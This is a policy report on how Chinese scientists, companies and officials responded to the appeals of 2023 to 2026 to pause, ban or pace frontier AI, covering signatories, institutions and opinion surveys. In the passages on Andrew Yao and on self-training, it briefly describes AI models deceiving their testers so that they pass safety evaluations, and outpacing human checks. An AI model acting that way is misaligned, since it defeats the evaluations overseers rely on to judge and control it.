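# Chinese scientists and institutions in the calls to pause or prohibit frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

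## What the calls asked for, and who takes part in China's AI policy debate

Between March 2023 and the end of 2026, scientists, campaigners and eventually the heads of AI companies issued a series of public appeals to slow, pause or prohibit the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The organisers were mostly American and addressed American companies first, because those companies trained most of these models. China has the other large group of developers. Some Chinese scientists signed the appeals, Chinese outlets discussed them and Chinese officials answered the later ones. It is harder to tell whether the idea of slowing down gained support in China's own policy debate.

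In September 2026 Axios quoted a US Treasury official who ruled out a pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (*Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Whether that is true depends on what China would be asked to do, and the appeals asked for quite different things.

### The four appeals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the 2023 pause letter. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they said governments should impose a moratorium if companies could not arrange a pause quickly. The letter gave no method for checking compliance.

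The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) narrowed the scope of the pause, excluding other AI research and the use of systems already on the market. The institute suggested measuring "more powerful" by the total computation used in a training run, with the pause applying above a threshold. It conceded that the coordination it hoped for would take longer than six months, and it replied to the objection that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. It described the pause as affecting "a very small pool of actors". No Chinese company was known to be among them in the spring of 2023, so a Chinese scientist who backed the letter was in practice backing a halt for foreign firms.

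Two months later the Center for AI Safety, based in San Francisco, asked for much less. Its 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no call for a pause, no threshold and no instruction to anyone. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could therefore sign it and go on training larger models, and several professors at Chinese institutions signed it as well. A signature is good evidence that a person takes catastrophe seriously, but no evidence that the person wants anyone to stop training larger models.

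In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went further than either text of 2023 by calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such AI safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the project. The organisers named no body to judge either condition and did not specify whose public would have to agree, a real gap for a ban that would have to hold in both the United States and China. The statement went less far in another respect, since developers could keep training ever larger models so long as none amounted to superintelligence. It has drawn more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

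In September 2026, the Trump administration officially renamed AI in general "Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). American sources after that date may therefore use the term for AI of any kind.

The appeals of 2026 came from inside the industry and used a new word, pacing. In June OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown of frontier development when safety work needed time to catch up. Anthropic had made a similar statement the week before, as Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. On 28 July 1,224 employees of frontier companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. The commentator Zvi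 Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that the employees wanted mechanisms ready for later use and were not asking anyone to change speed now. The employees cited competition as the reason for involving governments. Axios described a similar problem in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), where a laboratory that slows down alone risks losing ground to its competitors.

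Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the fullest version in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Then companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Last, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. He wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about aligning stronger ones.

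This plan brings in China at the final step, on terms its government has reason to dislike. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. His proposal combined safety cooperation with China and continued US export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei also assumes the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. A Chinese official could share all the safety concerns in these essays and still see them as a plan to keep China behind.

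Kanchwala, in *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed in September that pacing does not mean an end to innovation. At the end of November Altman proposed a different kind of measure, a limit on "how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", which would rise as confidence in safety measures grew. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that proposal and two steps Anthropic took alone: a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, and a 14-day wait before it uses any new frontier model to improve later ones.

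### Pause, prohibition, red line and pacing

A pause temporarily stops a defined activity. A prohibition forbids a defined thing until stated conditions are met, with no set end date. Pacing lets developers continue but limits how fast they may go. Daniel Eth, an AI safety researcher quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared a pause to braking a car, and pacing to choosing not to bolt a rocket engine to the back.

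A hypothetical case shows how much the demands differ. Suppose a company plans to train a model with ten times the computation used to train GPT-4. The model will write most of the company's code and help design its successor, but will still do worse than people at many kinds of mental work.

| Appeal | What the company would have to do | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 pause letter | Halt the training run, as would every other developer above the GPT-4 mark; go on selling and studying its existing models | At least six months, which developers would use to agree on safer practice |
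| 2023 extinction-risk statement | Nothing specific | There is no restriction |
| 2025 superintelligence statement | Nothing for this model; give up any successor meant to outperform people at essentially everything | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| 2026 pacing proposals | Train the model, but take time to test it, admit outside evaluators, and limit its use in building the successor | Developers speed up again as safety work catches up |

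A red line, by contrast, is a specified behaviour or capability that developers must never allow, whatever the pace of development. If copying itself to outside computers without permission were a red line, the company could train its model as fast as it liked, provided the finished system did not do that. A government can therefore reject a pause and accept red lines without contradicting itself. Chinese and Western scientists have drafted several such lines together.

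### Who speaks and who decides in China

The Chinese Communist Party sets policy direction, and state ministries carry it out. The Party is led by Xi Jinping, its general secretary, and the Politburo, a body of roughly two dozen senior leaders. The Politburo occasionally holds study sessions, at which an outside expert usually lectures on one subject. Officials across the country look to the published summaries for guidance. The April 2025 session was only the second on AI.

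The State Council, the cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, ranks below the Party leadership. The Foreign Ministry reports to it, speaks for China abroad and answers foreign journalists, but has no power over developers at home. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, does have that power, and shares AI regulation with the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning body, has lately taken a larger part. A Foreign Ministry statement in favor of AI safety therefore doesn't bind Chinese companies, but a regulator's rule to the same effect might stop a product launch.

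The scientists who appear most often in this debate work at a handful of institutions. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, place Tsinghua University in Beijing at the centre. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, teaches there, as does Xue Lan, a policy scholar who advises the State Council. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, runs a centre on international security there. Zeng Yi, who has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risk, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, builds models and tests them for dangerous capabilities. Several of these institutions belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that presents itself abroad as China's AI safety institute.

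Companies also take part in the debate and have their own access to the leadership. They include Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and the younger firms DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot AI. Singer and colleagues recount that within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met both Li Qiang and Xi. Scientists who want caution compete for the leadership's attention with entrepreneurs whose success the leadership is eager to repeat.

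State outlets differ in how closely their words follow the leadership's. The closest are *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee; *Qiushi*, the committee's theoretical journal; and Xinhua, the state news agency, which releases the official texts of speeches and meetings. Papers with a narrower role come next. *Science and Technology Daily* serves the science ministry, and *China Daily* publishes in English for foreign readers. *Global Times*, a combative tabloid owned by *People's Daily*, has more freedom and is a poorer guide to policy. News sites such as Shanghai's *The Paper*, and the commercial technology press, often translate foreign AI news without endorsing it.

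Articles in the same newspaper also differ in authority. An editorial in *People's Daily* expresses the leadership's view, while a signed article mainly expresses its author's, although the editors' decision to print it shows that the view is acceptable. For instance, after the Central Committee adopted the goal of an AI safety supervision system in July 2024, a senior official from Jiangsu Province wrote an opinion piece in the paper urging research on keeping general-purpose models controllable. Its publication showed that the topic was permitted, but the piece was not an instruction.

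### How scholars reach officials, and why silence is hard to read

Much of the communication between Chinese scholars and officials never becomes public. Some of it takes place in advisory committees. Xue Lan chaired the science ministry committee that issued ethical norms for AI in 2021, and Zeng Yi sits on a national committee for AI governance. Ministries also commission reports from universities and institutes, and the office that ordered a report decides who else may read it. A third route is the internal briefing, or *neican* ("internal reference"), a short memo that a news agency, university or think tank sends to officials. A leader's written comment on such a memo can start a policy process, and many Chinese universities count these comments as achievements when they assess their staff.

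So a scholar worried about frontier AI has good reasons to say so in a memo rather than in the newspapers. Singer and colleagues add that university presidents are generally Party officials and that research priorities follow national aims, currently growth through AI. Outsiders can seldom tell whether someone who never mentioned the 2025 superintelligence statement thought it foolish, or agreed with it but considered a foreign petition the worst way to persuade Beijing. Fear of raising the subject at all is a weak explanation for such silence, because Yao told a large conference in Shanghai in 2024 that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated".

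Public statements can also mislead, because speakers adapt them to their audience. CnAISDA's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first. Its website appears to exist only in English.

### Four levels of foothold

Influence from the appeals could show at four levels, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Individual support is the easiest kind to find, in signatures, speeches and survey answers. It counts for more when the person advises the government. It applies only to the text in question, so signing the 2023 extinction-risk statement does not show support for a pause. Signatures also need checking, because the Future of Life Institute admitted in 2023 that people had maliciously added false names to its letter.

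Discussion in state outlets would show that editors consider a slowdown a legitimate subject. The strength of that evidence would depend on the outlet's rank, the language, and whether the writer argued for a slowdown or only reported that foreigners had.

Evidence that the appeals influenced official language would be Party or government texts that name the dangers behind them, above all loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The ethical norms of 2021 already required that AI stay under human control, two years before the pause letter, so crediting the appeals for similar later phrases requires some further link in timing, wording or people. The government's motives are also uncertain. Singer and colleagues judge that its backing for CnAISDA stems mainly from a wish to take part in global discussions. A Chinese-language document addressed to officials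 who must act on it is therefore stronger evidence than a speech abroad.

Acceptance of limits on development is the most demanding level. It would require a rule, an agreement or at least a formal offer under which Chinese developers delay, restrict or give up a model because of the harm it might do. Company pledges would be weaker evidence, since a company can drop them. Rules that hold back a model over politically sensitive content would not count, even where they delay its release for months, because they address a different concern.

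## Chinese names on the letters of 2023 and 2025

Support from individuals, the first of the four levels, can be traced by name. The table below lists fifteen people with posts in mainland China or Hong Kong and the appeals on which their names appear. English lists print the given name first, so Zeng Yi is given as Yi Zeng.

| Person | Post | Appeal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | Professor, Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | 2023 pause letter; 2023 extinction-risk statement | One later memo for the pause letter; organisers' list for the other |
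| Ya-Qin Zhang (Zhang Yaqin) | Dean, Institute for AI Industry Research, Tsinghua University | 2023 extinction-risk statement; 2025 superintelligence statement | Organisers' list; press report |
| Andrew Yao | Professor, Tsinghua University | 2025 superintelligence statement | Organisers' announcement; press report |
| Zhang Peng | Chief executive, Zhipu (Z.ai) | 2025 superintelligence statement | Organisers' announcement and count |
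| Zhan Xianyuan | Assistant professor, Tsinghua University | 2023 extinction-risk statement | Organisers' list; press report |
| Zhang Jianyi | Professor, Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute | 2023 extinction-risk statement | Organisers' list |
| Alvin Wang Graylin | China president, HTC (a Taiwanese electronics company) | 2023 extinction-risk statement | Organisers' list |
| Cai Hengjin | Professor, Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, Wuhan University | 2023 pause letter | Interview; early copy of the list |
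| Zhang Yizhe | Associate professor, Nanjing University of Science and Technology | 2023 pause letter | Interview; early copy |
| Zhao Yaxiong | Chief executive, Tricorder Observability (cloud software) | 2023 pause letter | Press report; early copy |
| Alfonso Ngan | Associate dean of engineering (research), University of Hong Kong | 2023 pause letter | Interview; early copy |
| Chen Yongli | Founder, Edgenesis (internet-connected devices) | 2023 pause letter | Press report; early copy |
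| Zhu Xiaohu | Founder, Center for Safe AGI | 2023 pause letter | Early copy only |
| Liu Hao | Researcher, Zhejiang Lab | 2023 pause letter | Early copy only |
| Jia Xiaoxuan | Associate professor, Tsinghua University | 2023 pause letter | Early copy only |

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) has 31,810 signatures. The institute offers the letter in French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese but not in Chinese, so Chinese signers had to read it in English or in an unofficial translation.

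*List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a post on the blog Career Settler, copied the list when it still had only about 1,340 entries. Nine of those entries belong to people at organisations in mainland China or Hong Kong. Eight are in the table, and the ninth is Ilya Vinnikov, who heads a molecular neurobiology laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. No entry lists Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent or ByteDance as an employer.

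In April 2023, five of the nine explained their support to the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, in *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*. The trade magazine Communications Today reprinted the article in *International Circuit* with their full names and posts.

Cai Hengjin came closest to the letter's argument. He said the arrival of ChatGPT had refuted people who expected AI to take decades or centuries to become so powerful, and he thought "a couple of years" remained. He said people could not simply pray that a stronger AI would keep its compassion for them, and pointed out that ChatGPT had learned only from human language. His remedy was to use the remaining time to evolve alongside AI in the metaverse and coach it to be good, which differs from a halt in training because it requires an AI system to coach.

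Zhang Yizhe signed to support the letter's security concerns, though he said he did not agree with all of it. He wanted a better system for big companies to coordinate their development of large language models, which is closer to the pacing proposals of 2026 than to a six-month pause. He expected the models to raise productivity and put many people out of work.

Others raised concerns that the pause would not have addressed, because ChatGPT was already on the market and would have stayed available. Zhao Yaxiong, who had worked at Amazon, objected to people using ChatGPT to grade research papers about chatbots, which he saw as the start of letting AI judge human work. Alfonso Ngan talked about teaching. His university was asking students not to use ChatGPT for one semester while it worked out rules for homework and assessment, and he stressed that "we're not banning this forever". Chen Yongli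 said only that people should not take ChatGPT's power lightly.

In the remarks the newspaper printed, none of the five discussed whether a Chinese laboratory should stop anything. Das (2023) nevertheless suggested in *Halting AI*, an article for the Indian news site Firstpost, that the Chinese, like Elon Musk, wanted time to catch up. But the five held university posts or ran small firms that did not train large models.

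Signing this letter committed people to rather little. In its FAQs about the letter (2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that its staff had written the text with a few outside experts, that the other signers first heard of it when asked to sign, and that not all of them agreed with it "a hundred percent".

The evidence that Zeng Yi signed is thinner than for the five. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo updated in October 2026 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), names him as a signatory. MIRI is an American non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. His name is missing from the blog's early copy of the list, but the list later grew more than twentyfold. In April 2023 Zeng and his colleagues published a survey of Chinese opinion on the letter, *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (International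 Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance). It notes that some Chinese professionals had signed but does not say that he had. He probably added his name after the first days.

### False names on the list

One of the first names on the 2023 letter was a fake signature of Xi Jinping. Vice reported in *The Open Letter to Stop Dangerous AI Race Is a Huge Mess* that impostors had also signed as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. The South Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily, drawing partly on the *Guardian*, reported in *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* that Xi's name had been added without verification. Anthony Aguirre, an officer of the Future of Life Institute, confirmed to Pirate Wires for *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that the signatures of Altman and Bill Gates were also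 fake.

The institute blamed a leak, saying that someone had shared the letter on social media before its planned release, when checks on new signatures were still weak. Staff removed the false names and stopped displaying new signatures until they had verified each one. In its FAQs, the institute then vouched only for the names "on top of the list".

The blog's copy contains neither Xi nor Altman nor Gates, so it probably dates from after the clean-up. It still lists several people twice and attaches the credentials of the former US senator Timothy Wirth to a different name. Entries that nobody has confirmed in an interview, such as those of Zhu Xiaohu, Liu Hao and Jia Xiaoxuan, are therefore fairly good evidence but not proof. A common name without an affiliation, such as "Hao Liu" or "Peng Zhang", is weaker evidence because it could belong to any of thousands of people.

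### The extinction-risk statement

When the one-sentence statement appeared at the end of May 2023, the technology news site TechNode counted three Chinese experts among more than 370 signers: Ya-Qin Zhang, Zhan Xianyuan and Zeng Yi. The Center for AI Safety's published list also includes Zhang Jianyi and Alvin Wang Graylin.

Ya-Qin Zhang was the most prominent addition. He had been president of Baidu, the search company that later built one of China's first chatbots, before he moved to Tsinghua. Neither he nor Zhan appears in the early copy of the pause letter. Zhang signed the statement, which contained no demands on developers, within days, while the pause letter's Chinese signatories had been mostly mid-ranking academics and founders of small firms. Fifteen names are too few to prove a pattern, but the difference is what one would expect if senior people in China found it easier to warn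 of a danger than to ask anyone to stop.

After signing, Zeng published an article in *Global Times* under a headline calling for urgent global regulation of AI. In the version on his centre's website, *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*, Zeng (2023) argued that countries should work together to keep AI safe so that society could use it while ensuring its "steady and healthy development". He presented safety as a condition of development, as Chinese officials usually do.

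### Zeng Yi at the Security Council

On 18 July 2023 Britain convened the UN Security Council's first debate on AI. The official record lists two outside experts as briefers: Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Zeng, whom it identifies by his institute. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke for the government.

Zeng's text, which his centre published as *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), begins with the use of AI for sustainable development and peace, then turns to the weakness of current systems. He argued that they process information and seem intelligent but understand nothing, so people cannot trust them as responsible agents. AI should therefore not make decisions that directly end human life or conduct diplomatic negotiations, he concluded, and humans should always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons. He also objected to chatbots that write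 "I think", because in his view there is no "I" in the model and the phrase misleads people about what they are dealing with.

He then said that AI carries a risk of human extinction in the short term, because people have found no protection against AI that exploits human weaknesses, and the systems doing so do not understand life or death. He also saw a long-term risk of extinction, because nobody has given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind, which "may take decades to achieve".

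The first danger does not depend on larger models, so a pause in training would do little about it. The second would seem to call for something much longer than six months. If superintelligence were delayed until someone solved Zeng's problem, the delay would last decades by his own estimate. He did not draw that conclusion before the Council, but proposed that its members set up a working group on AI for peace and security, and that the UN take the central role in building a framework for AI development and governance. *Global Times* printed the briefing the next day.

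His later remarks are closer to the reasoning of the 2025 superintelligence statement. MIRI's memo quotes a March 2024 interview in which he warned that a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants. In April 2026, on a panel with US senator Bernie Sanders, he said that people had no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophe, and no practical method for doing so.

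### The 2025 superintelligence statement

More than 800 people had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence when the Future of Life Institute released it on 22 October 2025. Asia Business Daily, in *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, highlighted two Chinese scientists among them, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, and noted that they had signed amid intensifying AI competition between the United States and China. The institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, named Yao alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and listed Zhang Peng among AI company executives.

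Neither the newspaper nor the newsletter quoted the Chinese signers on their reasons. Yao had given a likely reason in June 2025 when, according to MIRI's memo, he warned that large models "will deceive people" once they become intelligent enough and asked for attention to existential risks. Deception bears on the statement's first condition, scientific consensus on safety, because researchers judge safety largely by testing models, and a model that deceives its testers could pass.

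It is unclear whether Zeng Yi and Xue Lan signed the 2025 statement. Neither name appears in the newspaper's report or the newsletter. The MIRI memo lists Zeng as a signatory of both 2023 texts but does not mention either man signing the 2025 statement. These sources name only a few of the many signatories, so the omissions are weak evidence that the two men did not sign. The total number of signatures is also unclear, since the Future of Life Institute gives 71,390 on the statement's own site and 134,015 on its page of open letters.

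Zeng's and Xue's remarks on the panel with Sanders suggest that they hold different views, regardless of what they signed. Zeng doubted that anyone can make superintelligence safe, which is close to an argument for the ban. Xue complained that the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI are fragmented and less effective than they should be, which someone who wants development to continue could also say.

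In 2023, Chinese signers were supporting a halt that would have restricted foreign firms. By the time of the 2025 superintelligence statement, Chinese companies had models close enough to the American ones that a prohibition, if it ever took effect, would restrict the signers' own colleagues and former students. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were willing to support it despite this.

### Zhipu's chief executive and the count by company

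The Future of Life Institute also checked how many current employees of eight AI companies had signed. It found six at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, none of them in leadership. It found no signatories at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. At Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, it found the chief executive, Zhang Peng, who was the only head of any of the eight companies to sign.

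The institute's newsletter mentions researchers from Meta among the signers, which contradicts the count. The newsletter may include people who had left the company, while the count covers only current staff.

The absence of signers from DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud is easy to overinterpret. Meta and xAI also had none, and the fifteen signers at the three leading American laboratories are a tiny fraction of their employees. The count omits Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, so it cannot describe Chinese industry as a whole. It also misses any employee who signed without naming an employer. Still, nobody listed DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, the two Chinese developers with the widest reach abroad, as their employer when signing the call for a ban.

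Zhang Peng's own signature is harder to interpret, because he endorsed a prohibition on what his company's work might eventually produce. Zhipu, where he is chief executive, makes its money by training large models. Since he signed, it has kept releasing stronger versions of its GLM series, and it is also pursuing models that take part in their own training.

Taken literally, the statement does not forbid anything Zhipu has done. The company has no superintelligent system, and it could keep training larger models without violating the statement until one of them became superintelligent.

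Self-training makes the prohibition harder to follow. When engineers run each stage of training, the company can test a model, discuss the results and decide whether to build the next one. If the model writes the training code, selects the data and evaluates the results, it may gain abilities faster than people can test for them, and there may be no obvious moment to stop. A developer that meant to honour the prohibition would therefore have to decide in advance at what measurable level of ability it would stop. The statement does not require this, and Zhang's signature does not commit Zhipu to it.

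A cynic would say that he gave up nothing by signing. The ban would also restrict the American leaders before Zhipu, because they are closer to the line. A more charitable explanation relies on the same competitive problem that American laboratories cite. A chief executive can sincerely want a ban that binds everyone and still train at full speed until there is one, since a company that stopped alone would lose its position without reducing the danger. Both explanations fit the signature. Publishing a stopping point, or asking Chinese regulators to impose one on the whole industry, would help to tell them apart.

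It counts in Zhang's favour that he had signed a similar statement before. The biographies on the website of International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, list him as a signer of the joint statement from the Beijing meeting. He also went further than his American counterparts. Altman and Amodei signed the 2023 extinction-risk statement, but none of the leaders of OpenAI or Anthropic signed the 2025 text.

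### Personal views and official backing

The signers' careers show that Chinese institutions tolerated their public support for these appeals. Zeng belonged to the national committee for AI governance when he signed the extinction-risk statement. Almost two years later, *Yi Zeng* (2025), from the Singapore Conference on AI, still listed him as a board member, and he was by then also founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, so signing had evidently not ended his access to official bodies. That tolerance is less striking for the 2023 texts, which would have placed little burden on Chinese companies.

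Some institutions also publicised the appeals. In May 2023 Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance posted *Stuart Russell on why AI experiments must be paused* (2023) on its English website. Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped draft the pause letter, sits on the institute's academic committee. The item contains only a sentence about the letter and a quotation from Russell, with no comment from the institute. The university's news item *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* covers a later joint statement more fully. That declaration concerns cyberattacks, biological misuse and better evaluation of models, and a Chinese university risks little by publicising its professors' signatures on these subjects.

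*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, published in the newsletter Logogram, rejects the suspicion that Chinese scientists talk about AI risk mainly to reassure foreigners, because most of the statements it collects are in Chinese and many come from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences. This is a good reply for speeches, but not for signatures on an English-language petition. Chinese readers would learn of those only if a Chinese outlet reported them, so a signature is weaker evidence of influence at home than a lecture in Shanghai.

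A signer's standing does not turn a signature into state backing either. The lists give a university or company beside each name to identify the person, and no Chinese institution itself signed any of the three appeals. Yao, for example, is a leading figure in CnAISDA, the network that represents China abroad on AI safety. Singer and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), found the network's claim to government support credible but its exact relationship with the government unclear. They explain that its form spares the government from choosing one institution over the others. Since the government's relationship even to the network is unclear, a statement Yao signed under his own name cannot be read as the government's position.

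## Surveys of Chinese opinion on a pause

Polls can in principle show how many people in China rejected the 2023 pause letter, which a list of signatures cannot. The first poll closed on 4 April 2023, within a week of the letter's release. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and its sister organisation, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, ran it as an anonymous online questionnaire and received 566 answers. Zeng Yi, who signed the letter, headed both centres.

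### The April 2023 survey

The centres published only percentages. The table converts them into people.

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 27.39% | 155 |
| Pause all research on large models for six months | 5.65% | 32 |
| Do not support a pause | 30.57% | 173 |
| A pause would not be effective | 29.51% | 167 |
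| Unaccounted for | 6.88% | 39 |

Zeng's team added the first two rows together and noted that supporters of some pause outnumbered opponents by 14. But 340 of the 566 respondents (60%) either opposed a pause or thought it would achieve nothing. Some of the doubters may still have liked the idea, so it would be wrong to count them all as opponents. The 32 people in the second row, who supported a halt to all large-model research, are the most relevant to Chinese policy because such a halt would have stopped Chinese companies too.

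Most supporters of a pause expected continued work on large models to affect society positively. Of all respondents, 487 expected this and 79 did not. Even if all 79 backed a pause, at least 108 of its 187 supporters expected a positive effect.

In written comments, supporters of a pause worried that people could not see inside models like GPT-4 and might lose control of them or misuse them. Some feared unemployment, and some feared the enslavement or destruction of humanity. Others wrote that development had outpaced effective regulation. Many opponents thought the benefits outweighed the harm, or that society could govern the models while continuing to build them. Some called a halt impossible and the appeal "just a show". A few thought large models were overrated and did not want national investment to favour them. Someone with that view could vote against the pause and still welcome less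 spending on frontier AI.

On a separate question, 514 people (90.81%) wanted ethics, safety and governance frameworks to be mandatory for every large model used in "social services". They included 143 of the 173 who opposed a pause.

People who worked on large models were more opposed to a pause than others, but the published text describes the figure inconsistently. It first gives 45.71% as the share of opponents who worked on large models, and later as the share of large-model workers who opposed a pause. The second reading fits the numbers better. No whole number of the 173 opponents comes to 45.71%, but 32 out of 70 does, and the 81.43% of large-model workers who backed mandatory frameworks is 57 out of 70. If the group had 70 members, 46% of them opposed a pause, compared with 28% of everyone else.

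Support among these practitioners was only slightly below average, with more than 27% favouring one of the two pauses. The main difference was that they rejected the idea outright, while others doubted that it would work. Respondents from psychology, the health and life sciences, the humanities and the social sciences were more favourable to a pause, but some of these groups were tiny. For example, 23.52% of psychologists and cognitive scientists expected harm to society, which would match four people out of 17.

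Another published figure cannot be right. Zeng's team reports that 0.15% of participants considered large models dangerous as a tool of competition between nations, but one person out of 566 is 0.18%. The number may be a misprint or a share of something else, such as written comments. The survey therefore gives no usable count of the people who raised rivalry between countries in 2023, before it became the main argument over pacing.

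The larger weakness is the sample. The paper does not explain how people came to the questionnaire, and respondents were not drawn at random from a list of the population, so nobody can calculate a margin of error or extend the results to the Chinese public. Respondents were also unusually well informed, since 92% already knew about giant AI models and 85% had used them. Zeng's followers may have been more likely to answer, and more sympathetic to a letter he signed. If so, support among the wider public was below a third.

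### Belief in the danger without a wish to stop

Between May and July 2021, Zeng's centres had already asked a more basic question, whether people should develop "strong AI", which covered both human-level AI and superintelligence. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reported 1,032 valid answers, which the researchers collected partly by sharing the questionnaire on the messaging app WeChat. Of the respondents, 68.41% thought strong AI would pose an existential risk to humans, and 77.13% thought people should develop it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45% held both opinions.

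This may be partly because most respondents did not expect strong AI before 2050. They also saw large benefits, especially in productivity. People who worked in AI were less likely than others to see an existential risk. But among the 63 respondents with honours from Chinese AI and computing societies, 72% saw one, slightly more than in the whole sample, and 79% still favoured development. Zeng and Sun concluded that preventing strong AI would go against the majority's view.

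A later survey found far less fear of AI. Corvino and Li (2024) polled 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024 and reported the results in *Survey*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*. Only 17.32% worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 63.71% did not. The students ranked misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, last among likely causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics.

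The gap between 68% and 17% comes mostly from how the questions were worded. Zeng and Sun asked about a hypothetical AI at or above human level, so respondents could agree that it would be dangerous without expecting to see it. Corvino and Li asked how worried people were, and only half of their students thought AI would ever become more intelligent than humans. When the students ranked the risks of AI, existential risk received the second-most first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

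### The pause question in 2024, and American answers

Corvino and Li also asked students about a pause, an idea they took from the 2023 letter. More opposed it than supported it, whereas polls in the United States have found clear majorities in favour. One of the more recent polls is Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), a survey of 1,509 adults.

| Poll | The pause in question | For | Against | Neither |
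|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, China, 2023 | Six months or more above GPT-4, or six months for all large models | 33% | 31% | 30% doubted its effect |
| Corvino and Li, two Beijing universities, 2024 | Six months or more, worldwide, for large-scale AI systems | 35% | 43% | 21% neutral or uncertain |
| YouGov, United States, 2023, as cited by Corvino and Li | Certain kinds of AI development | 58–61% | 19–23% | Not given |
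| Verasight, United States, 2025 | Until stronger regulations exist, for AI that can outperform humans at most tasks | 67% | 16% | 17% not sure |

The two Chinese surveys asked different questions, so their results do not show a trend. In 2023 respondents could answer that a pause would not work. In 2024 students who thought so had to either oppose the pause or answer neutral, which may account for much of the higher opposition. The 2024 question also proposed a broader measure, a worldwide pause on large-scale systems that would have included Chinese companies. About 360 students still supported it, many more than the 32 people who chose the broadest option in 2023.

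The American figures also depend on wording. The research group Rethink Priorities repeated the YouGov question but described the letter's backers as "some" technology leaders, where YouGov had mentioned more than a thousand, and found 51% support. That is still 16 points above the students' figure, but national samples of adults are not comparable with students at two elite universities, so the size of the gap between the countries remains uncertain.

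### No pause question since 2024

No published survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked people in China about a pause, a ban on superintelligence or the risk of extinction. No one seems to have polled Chinese AI researchers on these subjects since Zeng's team did. The 2023 and 2024 surveys came before the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, which made it much clearer what Chinese companies would give up by stopping.

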